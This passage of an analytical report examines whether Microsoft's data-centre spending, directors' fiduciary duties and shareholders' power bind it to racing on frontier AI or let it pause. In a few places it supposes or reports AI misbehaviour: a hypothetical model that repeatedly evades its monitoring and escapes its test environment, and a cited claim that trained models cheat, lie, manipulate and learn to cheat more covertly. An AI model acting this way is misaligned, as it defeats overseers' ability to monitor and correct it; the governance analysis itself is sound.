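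Most of the reduction from April's forecast of $190 billion for 2026 came from a change in accounting, so it is weak evidence that Microsoft has become more cautious. Microsoft now assumes that its buildings last 25 years, up from 15. A 15-year lease used to cover the whole life of a building and now covers only 60% of it, so more leases count as ordinary rent, which is not part of capital expenditure. techstock01 notes that the change lowered the forecast to about $175 billion without affecting what Microsoft planned to build.

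Capital spending has also shifted toward short-lived assets, mainly computer chips. In the quarter to September 2025, roughly half went on chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). On its earnings call the following July, Microsoft (2026) put the share for short-lived assets at about two-thirds, and by September 2026 it was three-quarters. Microsoft has to recoup the cost of chips much faster than that of buildings. But chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so Microsoft regularly gets to decide whether to replace them.

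### What Microsoft still owes

At the end of June 2026, Microsoft owed $743.8 billion under contracts it had already signed.

| Obligation, in billions of dollars | Due in fiscal 2027 | Due later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases | 32.4 | 411.1 | 443.5 |
| Purchase commitments, mainly for data centres | 169.0 | 25.1 | 194.1 |
| Construction | 29.8 | 4.7 | 34.6 |
| Debt and interest | 10.7 | 61.0 | 71.7 |
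| Total | 241.9 | 501.9 | 743.8 |

About three-quarters of the lease total, $329.1 billion, is for leases that have not started yet, mostly on data centres. The figure was $92.7 billion a year earlier. The leases begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and last up to 20 years. As BTW Media points out, some depend on conditions that the parties have not yet met, so Microsoft may never owe the full amount.

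The purchase commitments include take-or-pay contracts, under which Microsoft pays even if it does not take what it ordered. The company does not list chips or electricity separately. Almost 90% of these commitments fall due within a year, which suggests that Microsoft commits to equipment about a year at a time. It could therefore buy far fewer chips from mid-2027 without breaking most of its current purchase contracts. The data centre leases are much harder to get out of, and an empty data centre earns nothing, so Microsoft has a strong reason to keep buying chips to fill the buildings it leases.

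The payments due in fiscal 2027 exceed the $182.9 billion in cash that Microsoft's operations produced in fiscal 2026. That comparison overstates the strain, because some of the payments are running costs that the company has already subtracted from that figure. Its operating cash flow also grew by about a third last year, and it held $76.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Microsoft can probably pay, but switching off a large part of its data centres would be very expensive.

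Microsoft owes lenders $46.1 billion, about a third of its annual profit, so they have little power to demand faster growth. A start-up that had borrowed heavily to buy chips might have to keep releasing better models to satisfy its creditors, but Microsoft can't justify racing on those grounds.

None of these categories requires Microsoft to train a model. Microsoft owes the same rent on a data center whether it uses the chips there to train a superintelligence or to process payroll.

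### What Microsoft owes its customers

Microsoft also has obligations to its customers, and these are more closely connected to the race. Its backlog is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but that Microsoft can earn only by providing the services. The commercial part was $678 billion in June 2026 and $677 billion in September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

OpenAI's share can be estimated from figures that Microsoft has published. The commercial backlog was $368 billion in June 2025, as Microsoft reported at the time. Over the next year it grew by 84% in total, but by only 25% without OpenAI. If X is the amount OpenAI had already committed in June 2025, in billions of dollars, then a year later:

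backlog without OpenAI = 1.25 × (368 − X)

If X was zero, the other customers accounted for $460 billion of the backlog in June 2026 and OpenAI for the remaining $218 billion, or 32%. If X was $50 billion, OpenAI's share was about $280 billion, or 41%. OpenAI therefore accounts for at least 32% of the backlog, and probably more, because it was already a large Azure customer in June 2025. Much of its share presumably comes from the $250 billion it committed in the October 2025 agreement.

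Microsoft does not report its growth excluding Anthropic in the same way. If all of the $30 billion that Anthropic promised in November 2025 were still outstanding, it would be about 4% of the backlog. The true share is lower if Anthropic has already used some of that capacity and higher if it has since ordered more.

OpenAI matters less to Microsoft's current revenue. Microsoft's annual report confirms that revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-share payments, was $24.1 billion in fiscal 2026, about 7% of Microsoft's $331 billion total. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of the year. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) points out that Microsoft's profit on this business is unknown.

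Corden (2026) gives a much higher estimate in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Microsoft, however, told investors that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier model companies. Both figures could be right, because Microsoft's cloud business includes many products that are not AI, such as email, storage and databases. The 70% figure is more relevant to spending on AI chips, but it depends heavily on which sales count as AI.

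Customer contracts are also much shorter than the leases. The backlog has an average duration of about 2.3 years, while Microsoft's current finance leases have an average of 13 years left. Microsoft will therefore have to find new customers for the same buildings several times, and it can't know what they will want.

### The cost of six idle months

Microsoft spent about $88 billion on short-lived assets such as chips in fiscal 2026, which gives a starting point for estimating what a pause would cost. Its capital spending was $34.9 billion in the first quarter, about half of it on short-lived assets, and roughly $106 billion over the other three quarters, about two-thirds of it on those assets. The $88 billion estimate fits with the annual report, in which the original cost of Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software rose by $83 billion after subtracting anything it had retired.

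Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, which is called depreciation. Microsoft uses the straight-line method, in which every year bears an equal share:

annual depreciation = purchase cost ÷ useful life

It gives a useful life of two to six years for servers and network equipment, so the result depends heavily on which figure applies.

| Useful life | Depreciation per year | Depreciation over six idle months |
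|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $44 billion | $22 billion |
| 4 years | $22 billion | $11 billion |
| 6 years | $15 billion | $7 billion |

If chips last four years, leaving one year's worth of them idle for six months would waste $11 billion of their value. Microsoft could afford this, since it is about 8% of the company's $133.7 billion profit in fiscal 2026, but any chief executive would be reluctant to explain it.

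Depreciation is only a rough guide to the loss, because Microsoft records it whether or not the chips are running. The cost of leaving them idle is the revenue they would have earned, minus the electricity and other expenses saved. For a profitable business, this cost should be more than the depreciation. Azure brought in $33.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, so Microsoft would lose about $66 billion in revenue if it closed all of Azure for six months.

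A pause in training MAI models would be far cheaper. Suppose each of the 16,000 chips that pre-trained MAI-Base-2 cost $60,000, including its share of the servers and network. This price is an assumption, not one Microsoft has published. The total would be $960 million, and if the chips were depreciated over four years, a six-month pause would account for $120 million of depreciation. That is about 1% of the cost of leaving a year's worth of chips idle.

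Even that assumes Microsoft leaves the chips idle, when it could use them to serve customers. If engineers needed two weeks to switch them over, the wasted depreciation would be about $9 million. Microsoft AI certainly uses more than 16,000 chips once its experiments and later stages of training are included. But with ten times as many, the waste would still be only $1.2 billion for six idle months and about $90 million for a two-week switch.

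During a pause, Microsoft would also have to pay researchers who had less to do, some of whom might leave for a rival, and its next models would arrive later. These losses could easily be larger than the cost of the chips, but any company that paused would face them, however little it had spent on data centres.

### Can the same chips do both jobs?

This argument depends on whether Microsoft can move chips from training to serving customers. Nadella says it can. He told investors in October 2026 that Microsoft was building a "fungible fleet", meaning that it can move capacity to whichever use is worth the most. He had used the same phrase a year earlier, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

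Hood gave some evidence for this when she said that revenue from the Foundry service had beaten expectations partly because Microsoft had made its AI chips work more efficiently and given the spare capacity to customers. Training a model and serving customers can also be very similar work. Most of the chips in MAI-Thinking-1's largest reinforcement learning job only generated answers, as they would for customers.

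Chips can't switch perfectly between training models and serving customers. Pre-training needs thousands of chips in one place, with very fast connections between them, while most customers' requests need only a few chips at a time. A training cluster that served customers would waste some of its expensive network. It might also be far from the people using it, which matters for a voice assistant but hardly at all for an agent that works overnight. Chips that Microsoft designed for running models may be no good for training them.

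The switch also needs customers who want the capacity. Microsoft has long had more demand than it could meet, so training its own models means turning customers away. In October 2025 Nadella defended doing so, saying "We have to fund our own R&D and model capability", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. He added that he felt better the day after each refusal. Microsoft's data centres are therefore not forcing it to train models, and pausing MAI training would probably increase its revenue in the short run.

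A fall in demand would change this. If Microsoft had thousands of chips that nobody wanted to rent, training another model would cost it little more than the electricity and the researchers' time. Building too many data centres would therefore make racing cheap, and executives might choose to train a new model rather than leave the chips idle, though they would not be obliged to.

### Does Microsoft need ever more capable AI?

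The best argument that the spending commits Microsoft to racing is that the company has to cover its rising depreciation with sales, and customers may not buy enough AI unless it keeps getting better. Depreciation expense rose from $15.2 billion in fiscal 2024 to $22.0 billion in 2025 and $34.3 billion in 2026. It will keep rising, because the chips bought in fiscal 2026 alone would add $22 billion a year if they lasted four years. On this view, Microsoft has bought chips for the AI of 2028 and needs somebody to build it.

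There is good evidence that better models help pay for the chips. Nadella said big advances in OpenAI's models had directly benefited Microsoft's sales of them in the quarter to September 2026, and Hood said Microsoft had earned more per token. If progress stopped, rival cloud companies would probably compete more on price, and Microsoft would earn less from its chips.

However, these advances came from OpenAI. Microsoft can earn money from its chips by running any model that customers want, so depreciation gives it a reason to want better models but not to make them itself. Nadella told investors in July 2026 that Microsoft was designing its products so that "every model is substitutable". If that is true, Microsoft could pause work on the next MAI model and run its products on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else.

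Microsoft's own models are valuable mainly because they cut costs. Microsoft says that MAI-Image-2.5 reduced the cost of the AI chips behind PowerPoint's image features by up to 84%, and that one of its voice models saved 89% in its customer-service software. These savings come from small, specialised models, and they would continue during a pause because Microsoft could keep running the models it had already trained.

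Microsoft's research budget does not suggest that its own training is behind the construction boom either. The cash it paid for property and equipment rose 80% in fiscal 2026, but spending on research and development rose only 9%, to $35.6 billion. That budget covers the whole company, including AI training and the depreciation of equipment used for research. The comparison isn't perfect, because the cost of a new research chip is spread over several years, but a company building mainly for its own researchers would probably show a bigger increase in research spending.

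Nadella's stated goal is also more modest than Suleyman's. He said in October 2026 that Microsoft aimed to match the leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. This is close to Suleyman's original strategy of April 2025. A company with this goal would have to keep training new models to stay three to six months behind the leaders, but it would have less to do if they slowed down.

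### The slowdown of 2025

In early 2025 Microsoft slowed or dropped some data-centre projects, and in April it paused a $1 billion plan for three sites in Licking County, Ohio. It did this while AI was a top priority, which shows that a company of its size can change course.

The slowdown ended within months and was not a sign of restraint. That October, Hood said she had expected supply to catch up with demand but that it had not. Microsoft spent $34.9 billion in the quarter to September 2025, after forecasting about $30 billion. Directions on Microsoft reported that the company planned to nearly double its data-centre estate within two years.

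Microsoft's earlier changes to its construction plans are only moderate evidence about what it would do over a safety problem. It was adjusting those plans to its needs, and a company can drop an early project much more cheaply than it can leave a finished building. Microsoft also has less room to make such changes again, since the value of its leases that have not started is now more than three times what it was in June 2025. But it could still cancel plans for which it has not signed contracts, let purchase orders run out and delay replacing old chips. That would slow its growth over a year or two without breaking any contracts.

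### What investors expect

Investors' expectations are the least binding of the three kinds of lock-in, and investors may not want what critics think they do. When Microsoft reported in October 2026 that it had spent over $5 billion less than analysts predicted, its shares rose 2% to 5% in after-hours trading, depending on when each outlet checked. ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 % portant le chiffre d'affaires trimestriel* attributes part of the rise to relief that Microsoft could pay for its investments out of its own income. Azure's 48% growth also beat expectations, so the rise is only weak evidence of how investors feel about lower spending.

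It does suggest that investors care more about sales and cash than about the size of the construction programme. Microsoft expects to generate more cash than it spends over fiscal 2027 as a whole, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. A pause in MAI training would not threaten that forecast and might help Microsoft meet it. Investors might object later if Microsoft fell behind, but their power to act would depend on their votes and on the directors' legal duties.

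### Three possible pauses

How much the spending restricts Microsoft depends on what it would pause. If Suleyman stopped training a dangerous MAI model, Microsoft could use the chips to serve customers, keep running its existing models and meet every obligation in its annual report, so the spending doesn't excuse breaking his promise to stop. Nadella might still refuse to let him stop, perhaps because he feared becoming dependent on OpenAI again, but that would be a strategic choice and not something the spending required.

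Microsoft would find it much harder to stop other developers from training frontier models in its data centres, so its capital spending does tie it to frontier training as a supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic probably account for more than a third of the backlog, and both use computing power to train models as well as to serve customers. The public summaries of OpenAI's agreements do not mention any right for Microsoft to suspend service because it thinks a training run is dangerous. If Microsoft suspended service without such a right, it could be sued and lose two of its largest customers, while still owing rent on the buildings it had leased for them.

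An industry-wide pause on training falls in between. Customers would still want to use existing models, so most of Microsoft's chips would stay in use. But OpenAI and Anthropic might no longer need all the capacity they had ordered, and they might struggle to pay for it if their own growth slowed. Microsoft would still have two decades of leases, with fewer obvious customers for the capacity. Its spending therefore gives it more reason to oppose an industry-wide pause than to refuse to pause alone. This is awkward for Suleyman, who has called on the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, because his employer would have a lot to lose if they agreed to stop.

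## Shareholders, fiduciary duty and the power to stop

Microsoft's directors could lawfully keep Suleyman's promise to stop. A shareholder who lost money might sue them, but the suit would almost certainly fail, because courts rarely second-guess a board that makes an honest and informed decision. The same deference would usually protect directors who decided to carry on, so the law largely leaves the choice to them.

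### What the directors owe

Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors and officers to act with care and loyalty toward the company. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, where *RCW 23B.08.300 General standards for directors* requires a director to act in good faith, with the care of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position, and in a way the director reasonably believes to be in the best interests of the corporation.

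That standard doesn't mention profit or the share price. It also lets directors rely on reports from employees, lawyers and accountants if they reasonably believe those people are competent. This matters for AI because few directors could judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous.

The Washington State Legislature's bill *An Act Relating to the duties of corporate directors* (2007) would have added considerations to the test of what is best for a company, but the current statute has no such clause. Directors who wanted to stop a project for the good of humanity would be wise to explain how stopping also helped Microsoft. That would be fairly easy, because an uncontrollable model could bring lawsuits and fines and drive away customers who buy from Microsoft because they think it is careful.

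Judges also protect directors through the business judgment rule. A Washington appeals court set out the state's version in 1975, in *Nursing Home Building Corp. v. DeHart*. Managers are not liable for a decision if it was within the company's power and their own authority, and there is a reasonable basis for thinking they acted in good faith. The rule exists because judges know less about running a business than directors do, and because directors who had to pay for every honest mistake would avoid risks.

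The rule does not protect fraud, lawbreaking or self-dealing. Reid Hoffman had a conflict of interest in 2024, when he was on Microsoft's board and the company paid Inflection, which he had co-founded, for its technology and staff. A board normally handles a conflict like that by leaving the decision to directors with no stake in it.

### A shareholder sues over a halted model

Suppose Microsoft AI has spent $3 billion on a new general-purpose model. In late testing the model keeps getting around its monitoring, and three months of further training don't fix the problem. Suleyman recommends abandoning the model, Nadella agrees and the board approves.

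Microsoft's shares fall 4% the next day. MarketBeat's *Microsoft Corporation $MSFT Shares Sold by Burns Matteson Capital Management LLC* puts the company's market value at $3.64 trillion in November 2026, so a 4% fall would wipe out about $146 billion. A shareholder sues the directors, and the case goes roughly like this:

1. The $3 billion belonged to Microsoft, so she has to sue on the company's behalf, and any damages would go to the company. She must first ask the board to bring the case itself or show that asking would be pointless. That is hard to show when most directors are independent of management, as are ten of the eleven nominees for the board in December 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (2026).
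2. She argues that the directors were careless. They show that they read the test results, questioned the engineers and took advice from outside experts. That is enough, even if the experts later turn out to have been wrong.
3. She argues that they put the public ahead of the company. They produce minutes of the meeting, which record their concern about lawsuits, regulators and customers.
4. The judge applies the business judgment rule and dismisses the case, without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

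Even a shareholder who overcame these obstacles might recover nothing from the directors. Washington state law lets a company's articles of incorporation remove directors' personal liability for damages, except in cases such as intentional misconduct or deals from which a director wrongly profits.

Boards abandon expensive projects fairly often. In 2015 Microsoft wrote off about $7.6 billion from the phone business it had bought from Nokia, more than twice the loss in this example. A safety halt is less familiar, but a court would treat it much the same way. Different facts could make a halt harder to defend.

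| Change to the facts | Likely effect on the case |
|---|---|
| The directors saw no test results and took no advice | The claim of carelessness becomes much stronger |
| The directors say they would stop even if it hurt Microsoft permanently | They have trouble showing that they acted in the company's interests |
| A director owns a large stake in a rival that gains from the halt | The rule may not protect that director |
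| The board closes the whole AI business for good | The rule probably still applies if the board has good evidence, but shareholders might replace the directors |

*Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1919 Michigan case, shows the risk of openly putting other goals ahead of shareholders' profits. Henry Ford said that his shareholders had made enough money and that he wanted to spread the benefits of his company to more people. The court ordered the company to pay a larger dividend, but it refused to interfere with his plan to build a huge new plant because the judges did not consider themselves business experts. A Washington court would not have to follow Michigan law, and most directors would have better legal advice than Ford did.

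If the board saw the same test results and decided to keep developing the model because the engineers thought they could contain it, the business judgment rule would probably protect that decision too, as long as it broke no law. Critics therefore mostly can't rely on fiduciary duty to make Microsoft stop.

An executive's promise in an interview does not bind the board. Directors have to decide what is best for Microsoft at the time, and they can change company policy at any meeting. Microsoft could make the promise more durable by writing it into its articles of incorporation, because the board would then normally need shareholders' approval to remove it.

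### What a public benefit form adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore defend a halt without showing that it would make money in the long run.

But the directors decide the balance, and Delaware lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over it, so a member of the public who thought Anthropic was being reckless could not. The legal form makes it easier for directors to stop but rarely forces them to.

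The more important difference is who chooses the directors. Anthropic gave the power to elect a majority of its board to a trust whose members own no shares in the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the operating company's directors. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that those directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

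Microsoft's shareholders elect all its directors, and no outside body can halt its models the way OpenAI's committee can halt OpenAI's. Microsoft's board could create a similar committee without changing the company's legal form.

Washington also has its own alternative, the social purpose corporation. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Duties of director* (2023), its directors owe the same basic duties as Microsoft's but may also give weight to the social purposes in the company's articles. Microsoft could become one if its shareholders agreed. This would remove some of the doubt about whether directors may order a halt that helps the public but not the company. But they would still be free to give the social purpose very little weight.

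### The share price and Nadella's pay

Directors who are safe from lawsuits still have to worry about the share price. A 1% fall in Microsoft's shares, which is an ordinary movement, would reduce the company's market value by about $36 billion. That is roughly 300 times the direct cost of a six-month pause in training a model like MAI-Base-2, which might waste $120 million in chip depreciation. Investors' views of what a pause meant for Microsoft's future would therefore matter much more than the idle chips.

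It is hard to say what shareholders would think of a pause. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* reports that Microsoft's shares rose only 3% in the year before its October 2026 proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 15%. Microsoft's annual profit had grown by 31%, so investors were probably worried about something. If it was the cost of AI, which is an obvious candidate, a pause would look sensible to them. But they might equally have worried that Microsoft's products were falling behind, in which case a pause would alarm them.

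Nadella was still defending the investment that month. *'Working on reducing the cost of AI-powered services'* quotes his annual letter to shareholders, in which he wrote that his confidence in the long-term returns began with "being disciplined about what we build". He meant financial discipline, but a chief executive could use the same words to justify abandoning a model on safety grounds.

Nadella's pay gives him a more personal reason to care about growth. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, reports that Microsoft asked shareholders to approve $90.6 million for him, down from $96.4 million the year before. A 5% fall in revenue from Xbox content helped reduce his cash bonus, although Multiplayer.it notes that every other part of the business met or beat its targets. A long delay to an AI product could presumably reduce his bonus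 too, unless the board adjusted his targets.

His shares matter more than the bonus. MarketBeat reports that he directly owned 486,763 of them after a sale in September 2026. At the November price of about $490, they were worth $238 million, so a 10% fall would cost him $24 million, more than a quarter of his annual pay. The shares also give him some reason to be careful, since a disaster caused by a Microsoft model would hurt their price. But he would feel the cost of a pause almost immediately, while the disaster might never happen.

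Microsoft has changed executive pay for safety reasons before. In 2024, after serious cybersecurity failures, Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus, and it cut the bonus by about half. The company also made security part of its senior executives' performance reviews. It could do the same for AI by promising executives that a justified safety halt would not count against their targets. This would cost Microsoft little and make its promise to stop considerably more believable.

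### What shareholders have asked for

A shareholder proposal is a request that an investor puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Almost all are advisory, so a board can legally ignore one that passes, though that would be unwise. No AI proposal at Microsoft has come close to passing.

In 2023 the investment firm Arjuna Capital proposed that Microsoft report on how generative AI could spread false information and what the company would do about it. The proposal got about 21% of the vote, and it failed again in 2024. That year the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, submitted a new proposal about the risks of improperly using other people's data to train AI. It got about 36%.

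The group tried again in 2025. Its proposal, the National Legal and Policy Center's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight* (2025), called Microsoft "an early leader in the AI arms race", partly because of its partnership with OpenAI. Support fell to 13%. The table gives the results Microsoft (2025) published for that year's proposals related to AI or the data centres that run it. The percentages exclude abstentions.

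| Report that the 2025 proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Data operations in countries with serious human rights problems | 27.48% |
| Whether Microsoft's human rights checks work | 26.34% |
| Oversight of the data used for AI | 13.36% |
| AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.75% |
| Censorship in generative AI | 0.69% |

The board opposed all of these proposals. It has usually responded to requests for AI reports by saying that Microsoft already publishes enough about the subject.

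AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) lists four shareholder proposals for 2026, and the board opposes them all. Two repeat the human rights requests from 2025, one concerns the climate and one would separate the jobs of chair and chief executive. Shareholders vote on them on 8 December, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026). The proposal on AI data is not among the four. Under US securities rules, a company can leave out a proposal if shareholders have voted on its subject twice in five years and less than 15% of votes supported it the second time, so Microsoft could probably have refused a third attempt.

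The proposal on human rights checks is the closest of the four to the dispute about containment, because it concerns whether Microsoft can tell when customers misuse its AI and cloud services. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, reports that an order of Catholic sisters and 55 other shareholders filed it. Together they own more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares, almost four times as much as the previous year's group owned but less than 0.01% of the company.

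One of the investors' examples is the Israeli military's use of Azure, which Microsoft acted on only after press reports. Microsoft published a summary of its review in June 2026, but the investors say it does not explain the review's methods or specific findings. They also say employees had been raising the same risks since 2024, and Microsoft fired four workers who took part in protests in 2025. The investors think the firings look like retaliation and may discourage other staff from reporting problems. Microsoft might well dispute this, but the concern applies equally to staff who might report an AI safety problem.

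None of the AI proposals on Microsoft's ballots from 2023 to 2026 called for the company to slow down, or to say what would make it stop developing a model. Shareholders have therefore not voted on its promise to stop. An investor who wanted to test that promise could ask for a report on who at Microsoft can halt a model, what evidence they would need and whether they have ever done it.

The proposal to separate the roles of chief executive and board chair, both held by Nadella, could matter more than any report. If Suleyman wanted to halt a model and Nadella did not, the directors would have to judge a dispute between Suleyman and their own chair. An independent chair could make it easier for them to hear Suleyman's case. Manifest's *Microsoft Shareholder Proposal No Action SEC* reports that Microsoft left a similar proposal off the 2025 ballot. The proposal's sponsor, John Chevedden, urged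 shareholders to vote against Sandra Peterson, who chaired the board's governance committee, but she received almost 97% of the vote.

Shareholders may soon find it harder to put these questions to a vote. In September 2026 the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to end the agency's oversight of shareholder proposals and leave the matter to the states. Microsoft agreed with the National Legal and Policy Center to keep its existing eligibility rules for another year, according to CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). Microsoft deserves credit for this, but the agreement covers only one more round of proposals.

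Investors' real power is to replace directors, and they have shown little interest in using it. Every nominee in 2025 got more than 91% of the vote, and Nadella got 93%. Nobody controls Microsoft the way Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, through shares with extra votes. Insiders own 0.03% of the company, according to MarketBeat, while institutions and hedge funds own 71%. A few large fund managers could therefore strongly pressure a board that paused work on superintelligence, or protect it from other investors.

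### The duty to watch for disasters

Directors can also be held liable for doing too little. Since *Caremark* (1996), Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Washington courts often look to Delaware law when their own leaves a gap, so this duty may well apply to Microsoft's directors.

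For a long time these claims almost always failed. In 2019, Delaware's highest court allowed a case to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Two years later a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over their oversight of aircraft safety after two crashes of the 737 MAX. That case settled for $237.5 million.

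Microsoft's board is in a better position than Blue Bell's was. Its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees corporate social responsibility, including the company's policies on responsible AI, and reviews policies, programmes and performance with management. The committee can ask executives difficult questions and take a concern to the full board, which can overrule Nadella or dismiss him. But reviewing a programme is a much weaker power than blocking a release, and the committee also has to cover environmental sustainability.

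The directors' own knowledge matters too. Hoffman, who has more experience of building AI companies than most directors, leaves the board in December 2026. The new nominee is John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He knows technology well, but Stripe helps to run Copilot's shopping feature and is developing payments for AI agents. Microsoft considers him independent, and a single link like this is not unusual, but he might want to recuse himself from decisions on restricting agents that buy things.

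Suppose the committee received a report that a Microsoft model had twice escaped its test environment, and the directors never discussed it. If the model later did serious damage, shareholders would have a plausible claim. If the directors had discussed the report, ordered better security and let the work continue, the claim would probably fail, because directors have a duty to pay attention and respond honestly, but not to make the right decision.

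New AI laws make directors' fiduciary duty stricter. Delaware judges are reluctant to punish directors for taking a business risk that turned out badly, but directors may not knowingly let a company break the law. When a law requires Microsoft to follow its own safety framework, its directors may not knowingly let it ignore the framework's pause clause. The European rules probably matter most for now, because Microsoft's models may still be too small for California's law to cover.

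### When a safety promise misleads investors

American securities law gives shareholders another way to hold Microsoft to its public statements. An investor can sue over a false or misleading statement if it was important to investors, the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and the investor lost money when the truth came out. Whether a safety statement meets this test depends mainly on how specific it is.

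| Statement | Could investors sue over it? |
|---|---|
| Developers should not build what they cannot align | Almost certainly not, because it is an opinion about what people ought to do |
| Microsoft will stop if it loses control of a system | Only if Microsoft did not intend to stop when it said so |
| Microsoft tested this model before release and rated its risk as medium | Yes, if Microsoft knew it was untrue and the other conditions hold |

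Most of Suleyman's statements are of the first two kinds. A plaintiff would need something like an internal message showing that Microsoft had already decided never to stop, because changing one's mind is not fraud. The statements in Microsoft's safety framework and test reports are more specific and therefore riskier for the company.

Microsoft has warned in its 10-K annual reports for several years that flaws in how it develops or uses AI could harm its reputation and expose it to legal claims. Such warnings give a company some protection, because investors can't easily claim that they weren't told. The protection is weaker if the harm has already happened. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers Washington State let investors sue Facebook for describing misuse of user data as something that *could* happen, when the company allegedly knew that it already had. If a Microsoft model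 had escaped its controls in a serious way, a 10-K that described this only as a possibility could be misleading.

The SEC can bring its own cases. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Those cases concerned what the firms' AI could do rather than how safe it was, but the same basic rule against deceiving investors would apply to safety claims.

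A private lawsuit could cost Microsoft much more than California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the company's market value fell by 5%, or $182 billion, when the truth came out, even a small fraction of that loss would far exceed the penalty. But only people who traded Microsoft's shares could claim, and they would have to connect their loss to the false statement. Someone harmed by the model would get nothing from the case unless they also owned shares.

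## The argument that responsible companies should lead

The law lets Microsoft's directors stop pursuing superintelligence or continue, so they need some other reason to continue. The most respectable is the responsible-incumbent argument, which holds that careful companies should stay at the frontier because less careful ones would otherwise lead it. This argument is much stronger for a company that already leads than for one trying to catch up. Microsoft has real influence over AI, but most of it comes from its data centres and customers and would remain without a superintelligence team.

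### Five premises

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever any one company does.
2. How safely they build it depends partly on who is in the lead.
3. This company is safer than the ones it would displace.
4. Being at the frontier gives a company influence that it would not have if it stayed out.
5. That influence reduces the danger by more than the extra competition adds to it.

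If all five are true, a careful company does more good by competing than by abstaining.

Other developers used this argument long before Microsoft had a superintelligence team. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two helped found OpenAI that year. Several of OpenAI's senior staff later left and founded Anthropic, which has made the argument more openly than anyone. It describes its existence as a bet that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. Microsoft's executives have defended parts of the argument but do not seem to have made it in full.

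### Would somebody build it anyway?

Suleyman came close to defending the claim of inevitability in *The Coming Wave*, where he argued that useful technologies nearly always spread and that containing AI would be extremely hard.

Critics can object that the forecast helps make itself true. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and if each continues because the others will, the technology is inevitable only because they all think it is. A defender can reply that no company can break this pattern alone. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and held it back for research, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race intensified.

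Suleyman's recent statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that development is inevitable. In the interview of 30 November 2026, he said developers should stop if they cannot control what they are building, and Prime, a Russian news agency, reports that he also thought development should slow down. Asking other companies to stop makes little sense unless they might do so.

Suleyman's promise to stop creates a deeper problem because it can conflict with the responsible-incumbent argument. If Microsoft had the best model in the world but stopped because it could not be sure of controlling it, a less careful company would take the lead, which is the outcome Microsoft is supposed to prevent by leading. Suleyman could answer that a system nobody can control is equally disastrous whoever builds it, so nothing is gained by building it first. That answer works when the system is clearly out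 of control. It helps much less when the engineers are 90% sure they can contain the model and believe their nearest rival would go ahead at 70%. In that case, the argument favours carrying on even though the doctrine, at least in its stricter versions, favours stopping.

### Does it matter who leads?

Suleyman thinks developers differ. He told Herrera in September 2026 that there was not "sufficient alignment in the industry that the purpose of technology is to serve humanity".

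The companies may differ less in practice than in belief, because they train their models in similar ways. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano, who helped to invent one of the main training methods and later led safety work at the US government's AI agency, thinks none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. If he is right, a careful company in the lead would run into the same failures as a careless one.

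Even if every developer uses the same methods, a careful leader could run into the same problems more slowly and with better safeguards. The company in front decides how long to test a model, how well to isolate it during the tests and whom to tell when something goes wrong. These decisions matter a great deal, so this premise is probably the easiest of the five to defend.

### Is Microsoft safer than the companies it would displace?

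In December 2025 Suleyman described his commitment to containment and alignment as "novel" in the industry, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* (2026), which implies that Microsoft's rivals had no equivalent. Yet Windows Central reports that he said of those rivals, "I don't want to judge how they're operating". The claim that Microsoft is safer than other companies is hard to defend without judging them.

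By the following September he was willing to criticise one of them. His essay "A warning about 'model welfare'" faults Anthropic for training Claude to expect that it may be conscious. He argues that an AI system that believes its rights are under attack could become impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). He also objects that Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to shape the model's character, invites Claude to refuse to help Anthropic as a "conscientious objector".

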